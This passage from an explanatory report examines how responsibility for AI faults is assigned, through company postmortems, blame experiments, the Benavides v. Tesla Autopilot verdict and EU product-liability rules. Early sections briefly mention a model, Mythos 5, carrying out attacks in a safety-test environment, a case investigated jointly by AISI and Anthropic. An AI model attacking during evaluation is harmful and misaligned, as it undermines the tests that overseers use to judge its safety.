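| Corrupted Claude output | Hand-written | Up to 8 days | Reversed the setting |
| Grok's posts in July 2025 | Hand-written, at least in part | 16 hours | Code and instructions |
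| Goblins | Learned | At least 5 months | Reward, training data and instructions |
| Mythos 5's attacks | Learned, with errors in the test | Less frequent in later models, for uncertain reasons | Training and test environments |

A fault in hand-written code usually begins with a change that someone made on a particular date. Engineers can reverse only that change on the live system, which is close to a perfect intervention. To undo a learned behavior, they would have to return to an earlier model and lose everything else it had learned since, or train the model again. New training changes many things at once, so better behavior in a later model is weaker evidence about what was wrong with the earlier one.

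Urgency explains some of the difference in speed, since nobody needed to stop the goblins within 16 hours. Hand-written code can also be hard to diagnose, as the compiler bug was, even though the engineers could inspect every line. A learned fault can also originate in something people wrote. Someone at OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward, so the search ended at a decision people could change, even though nobody had chosen the goblins. Anthropic has found no equivalent decision for Mythos 5.

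### Companies as their own investigators

Outsiders were often the first to see these faults. Users complained about Claude's answers and GPT-5.1's manner, and anyone on X could read Grok's posts. But only the companies had the routing records, the rewards and the full prompts needed to find the cause, so the public depends on what the companies choose to release to learn what went wrong.

First accounts of a fault tend to be too narrow. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quotes Anthropic's notice from early September that the routing bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with the impact increasing from 29 August. That was fair for most of the month but not for the hour in which the bug affected 16% of requests. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the official log of the incident, shows that on 12 September the company added Opus 3 to the list of models affected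 by a bug it had already announced as resolved. These corrections look like ordinary progress in an investigation, and Anthropic published them itself.

A company also has a reason to blame a setting, a prompt or an employee's permissions, because it can then announce that it has fixed the problem and that its main product is sound. xAI, Amazon and, in July 2026, Anthropic all gave explanations of this kind. Anthropic later changed its explanation after running the replays. In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic also said its models were not at fault, but in that case it had identified three bugs, with known dates and a separate fix for each. Admissions that run against a company's interest, such as Anthropic's in September 2026, deserve more trust, although openness can also be good publicity, especially when the fault is harmless, as in the goblin case.

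Published cases are also a poor sample of all faults, because someone has to notice a fault and the company has to decide to explain it. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Few outsiders could repeat a search like that. We therefore can't use a count of published postmortems to estimate how often the learned part of a system is to blame.

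The arrangement for investigating the AISI incident was better, because two organisations with different interests examined the same run. AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had made the model, so each could have blamed the other. They agreed on the main facts, and each described its own failings. The two analyses were not fully independent, since Järviniemi and colleagues discussed their findings with Anthropic as they worked. AISI has also given the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. Anthropic has published the full transcript of its own worst incident, so anyone can check its interpretation of that run. Repeating its replays is harder, because that requires access to Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off, which Anthropic controls.

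## How people and courts assign responsibility

When an AI system causes harm, managers, regulators, judges and jurors decide who is responsible, and few of them would use a formula. Psychologists have tested how closely ordinary people's judgements follow the degree of responsibility. Courts have their own rules for cases where nobody can establish what would have happened otherwise.

### Judging players in a team game

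*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) tested Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility on 40 people recruited online. Participants judged game show contestants who had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. In some challenges the team won if any one player succeeded, in others only if every player did, and some mixed the two rules. Participants first rated how critical one player, A, was for the team's outcome in each challenge. They then saw nine sets of results and used a slider to rate A's responsibility for each.

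The degree of responsibility measures how close A came to making the difference, while criticality is how important A's contribution seemed before anyone played. The two often go together, but the game separates them. A simple rule matched the criticality ratings very well: a player scores 1 if the team cannot win without them, and players who can replace one another share the 1 equally. For a team of two, the measures compare as follows.

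| Rule for winning | Result | A's degree of responsibility | A's criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | Both succeed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both must succeed | Both succeed | 1 | 1 |
| One success is enough | Both fail | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both must succeed | Both fail | 1/2 | 1 |

The measures agree about successes but rank failures in opposite orders, and participants' judgments of failures followed the criticality ranking. If all four members of a team fail, A's degree of responsibility is 1 when one success would have been enough and 1/4 when all four had to succeed, but participants held A more responsible in the second case.

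Closeness affected A's rating even when criticality stayed the same. A's average rating out of 100 was 48 when two other players' results had to change before A could make the difference, 58 when one had to, and 82 or 90 when A could have changed the result alone. Criticality also affected A's rating when closeness stayed the same, raising it from 25 to 66 in one comparison.

The degree of responsibility alone had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, and a weighted combination of the degree and criticality had a correlation of 0.90. Combining criticality with the plain but-for test gave 0.89, so the 0.90 is only weak evidence for Chockler and Halpern's formula over the but-for test. The rating of 48 for a player who could not have changed the result alone is better evidence against the but-for test, which would assign that player no responsibility.

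People also assign more blame for worse performance. In an earlier experiment that Lagnado and colleagues describe, players estimated the number of triangles in a figure, and under one rule the team lost if anyone was wrong by more than two. A player who was wrong by four got more blame than one wrong by three, though either error was enough to lose. A document reader that recorded the refused applicant's income as 2,400 would probably get more blame than one that recorded 24,000, even if the scorer returned "high risk" both times.

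For uncertain outcomes, Lagnado and colleagues suggest measuring a player's criticality by the proportion by which that player's failure lowers the chance of success. Suppose success means that a loan is approved, and an observer expects the scorer to return "low risk" 70% of the time and the fraud rule to stay silent 95% of the time. If the observer also expects the reviewer to override 5% of refusals, the scorer's criticality is 0.95 and the reviewer's is 0.34. If the expected override rate is 90%, the scorer's criticality falls to 0.10 and the reviewer's stays at 0.34. Nobody has tested this on loans, but it suggests that a bank could shift blame from its scorer to its reviewer by advertising careful human review.

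The players in these games acted independently and had no authority over one another. Lagnado and colleagues leave open whether the same principles hold for a manager and employees, a case closer to the reviewer's position.

### When a person and a machine both fail

In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

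Suppose the main driver heads for a pedestrian and the second driver fails to step in. Either could have prevented the death, so each has degree of responsibility 1, and swapping the person and the machine does not change the equations. The participants' leniency towards machines must therefore come from something outside the equations, perhaps from what they think a person ought to notice. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and suggest setting safety standards through legislation instead.

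In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A light in the control room showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. Operators misread the situation and took much of the blame.

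Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the position of operators who get more blame than their control over the events justifies, so it doesn't fit everyone whom an inquiry criticises. It may fit a reviewer who has ten seconds per file, but not one who has an hour and the applicant's payslip on her desk, although both have the same degree of responsibility for the refusal.

An AI tool can also lead people to hold a professional to a higher standard. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), people acting as jurors read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI tool had detected the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. Telling them how often the tool raised false alarms tended to make them more lenient toward the radiologist.

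Some facts about a system can change whom people hold responsible, but a general promise of explanations may not. In three experiments with 1,153 participants, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023, *Blaming Humans and Machines*) found that an AI system's explainability did not affect how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. However, participants did not receive a causal model showing which parties could have prevented the harm. Such a model might well move some blame from a reviewer to her bank. Who drew the model would also matter, since Lagnado and colleagues suspect that people in a dispute are good at building causal models that favour their own side.

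### What a claimant has to prove

Before a court awards damages, the claimant normally has to prove cause in fact, meaning that the defendant's conduct or product contributed to the harm. Courts start with the but-for test, which is whether the harm would have happened without that conduct or product. *11th Circ. Declines To Disturb Tesla Crash Suit Dismissal* (Konnath, 2025) reports that in March 2025 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim over a teenager's death in a Tesla crash, because there was no evidence that a fire retardant in the car's batteries would have saved him.

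The standard of proof in most American civil cases is "more likely than not". *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) explains how Florida applies this standard to defective products. The claimant must show that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury, though it need not be the only cause or even the main one. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the defendant wins.

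For a single suspected cause, this resembles asking whether the probability of necessity is above one half. The bounds showed that it was not for the misread income. If the bounds run from 0 to 1, the claimant normally loses.

Under this rule, a claimant who shows a 51% probability of causation can recover full damages, while one who shows 49% gets nothing. No formula for the degree of responsibility has such a jump, but a court has to decide for one side or the other.

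The "substantial factor" test also helps with overdetermination. If two fires merge and destroy a house that either one alone would have destroyed, courts have long been willing to treat both as causes, much as the NESS test and the Halpern-Pearl definitions do.

A claimant must prove proximate cause as well as cause in fact. Proximate cause roughly means that the harm was a foreseeable result and not a freakish one. This requirement stops liability from extending back to the start of every causal chain.

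### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He had pressed the accelerator and was travelling at 62 miles per hour, above Autopilot's limit of 45 for that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

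In the District Court's account of the evidence, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked vehicle and a pedestrian. It gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. Before the trial, Tesla said that the crash "had nothing to do with" Autopilot (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

The claimants made two main causal arguments. The first was that the car should have warned McGee or braked once it detected the obstacles. Their expert Alan Moore testified that this would have left enough time to avoid the collision, or at least to greatly reduce the speed. Tesla replied that its braking system was built for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one.

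In the second story, Autopilot had made McGee complacent. Let G = 1 if Tesla prevents drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, L = 1 if McGee is watching the road, and B = 1 if the car brakes in time:

L = g(G)

Crash = not L and not B

As with the safety driver in Tempe, g(0) = 0 and g(1) is unknown. The claimants' other expert, Mary Cummings, conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have handled his phone without Autopilot. Tesla asked the judge to end the case before trial, partly on this ground. The judge refused, because at that stage the claimants did not have to rule out with certainty that he would have done so. They had evidence that Autopilot made drivers less attentive. Tesla's records showed that McGee had been locked out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months, and that he often got it back by briefly putting the car in park.

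The car's software was partly opaque too. Cummings could not tell whether the emergency braking had failed or Autopilot had suppressed it. An engineer repairing the car would need to know which had happened, but it made little difference to liability because Tesla supplied both systems and would be liable for either. If another company had supplied the brakes, the same gap in the evidence could have determined which company had to pay.

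In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla had to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant's conduct. More than four-fifths of the money therefore depended on the jury's view of Tesla's behaviour rather than on its share of the responsibility.

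No causal formula produces the jury's 67–33 split from these facts. If McGee's attention and timely braking would each have prevented the crash, each failure has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2. The claimants also pointed to several missing safety features. If three of them are counted separately, and each would have worked, McGee's share is 1/4 and Tesla's is 3/4. The jury was dividing fault, so it could weigh how badly each party had behaved as well as what each had caused. Its split fits the leniency towards machines in the experiment by Awad and colleagues, but one verdict is weak support, and jurors had good reasons to blame a driver who was not looking at the road.

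The effect of the shares also depends on who sues. McGee had settled with the claimants separately, so he was not a defendant. Marquette Law School points out that in most fatal Autopilot crashes the driver dies. Under the shared-fault rules in most American states, a driver who was 67% responsible would collect nothing, so Tesla would have paid no compensation for the same defect.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed. In July 2026, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cap would be a little under $130 million. A U.S.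 Chamber of Commerce case page (2026) listed the appeal as pending after those briefs.

Part of the appeal concerns which alternatives a court may imagine. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, lists three features that the claimants said were missing: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber argues that these were not standard in 2019 and that the third could make a car brake for hazards that did not exist. The claimants had partly answered this in the lower court by saying that Cadillac already restricted its system to suitable roads.

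The Halpern-Pearl definition lets the modeller change a variable to any value the model allows, so the modeller could consider a car with all three features. Under Florida law, courts judge a design by the technical knowledge available when the company made the product. A court can therefore agree that a feature would have saved Benavides Leon and still decide that its absence was not a defect.

### Causation by a chatbot

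A person's own decision often comes between a chatbot's output and the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of conversations. In its answer in November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use.

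Even if all these statements are true, they do not settle the but-for question. A person who was already at risk might still have lived if a conversation had gone differently. OpenAI could replay its model's side of the conversations but not the boy's, and the same obstacle arises with the drivers in Tempe and Key Largo. The argument about terms of use concerns what the user was entitled to do, not what the chatbot's messages caused.

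### The European Union's presumptions

European legislators have dealt with this problem of proof more directly. The revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). Manufacturers are also liable for defects that arise while a product is still under their control, for example because they failed to supply a security update (Covington, 2025).

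A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an understandable form, so a company may not be able to satisfy the order by handing over millions of lines of logs. If proof is still missing, the directive allows several presumptions:

- *Defect.* The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
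- *Causal link.* The court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- *Excessive difficulty.* The court presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. Suppose a household robot with a learned controller injures its owner after a defective update, and the manufacturer has deleted the earlier version. Nobody can then show what the robot would have done without the update, so under the ordinary burden of proof the owner would probably lose. Under the directive, if the injury is typical of the defect, the court presumes the causal link, and the manufacturer loses unless it produces evidence to the contrary.

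A manufacturer that had kept the earlier version could rerun both versions. If the injury was very likely with either one, the manufacturer could use that result to challenge the presumption. The directive thus gives companies a financial reason to keep runnable copies of their models.

These rules take effect only through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted the member states' progress in August:

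| Stage in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | 12, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland |
| First steps only | 7, including Austria, France and Ireland |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The national versions differ on points that matter for learned components. Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits that. Most of the states Covington lists let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but Finland's draft does not. A developer might well use that defence for a neural network's unexpected behaviour. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, whereas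 Finland's lets them decide only how existing evidence is presented. Neither rule clearly lets a court order a company to rerun a model.

### Records and explanations under the AI Act

The Product Liability Directive would not help the refused applicant, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a party's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so such claims depend on each country's existing law.

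The EU's AI Act classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. It does not require a bank to keep a runnable copy of a scorer or save its random draws, so a bank could comply and still be unable to find f(0).

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The organisation that used the system must explain what role it played and the main elements of the decision. The applicant could learn that the scorer had rated her "high risk", and perhaps that her income was the main reason, which would let her spot the mistake. But the Act does not class software for detecting financial fraud as high-risk, so she would not have this right if the refusal were based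 only on the fraud rule.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category.

### Where formula, intuition and law diverge

All three start from the same question, whether the outcome would have been different, and all three accept that an event can be a cause even when the answer is no. They part over what else counts:

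| Situation | Degree of responsibility | People in experiments | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two failures were each enough | Lower for each | Lower, but not zero | Can treat both as causes |
| A contribution seemed crucial beforehand | No effect | More responsibility | Can matter through duty and foreseeability |
| A person and a machine both failed, and either could have prevented the harm | Equal | More blame for the person | Division of fault is up to the jury |
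| The counterfactual is unknown | A range | Not tested in these studies | Burden of proof or a presumption decides |

Criticality should count for more than it does in the formulas, because it resembles a duty. A player has a special reason to try hard if the team cannot succeed unless they do, and a supervisor has a special reason to watch if they are the only safeguard. Audita's verdicts come closer to capturing this than a single number does, because they list duty and breach separately. People's leniency towards machines is harder to defend, since it can leave a company with too little reason to repair its product.

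The last row matters most for learned components. The ordinary burden of proof, like the Blackstone rule described earlier, favours the suspected party when a fact such as f(0) is missing. In the cases they cover, the directive's presumptions instead count the missing fact against the manufacturer. A causal model cannot show which rule is better, because the rules differ over who should lose when evidence is missing. There is a good case that the manufacturer should lose, because it decides what to log and whether to keep the old model. The case is weaker where even the manufacturer could not have obtained the evidence, as with what a distracted driver would have done.
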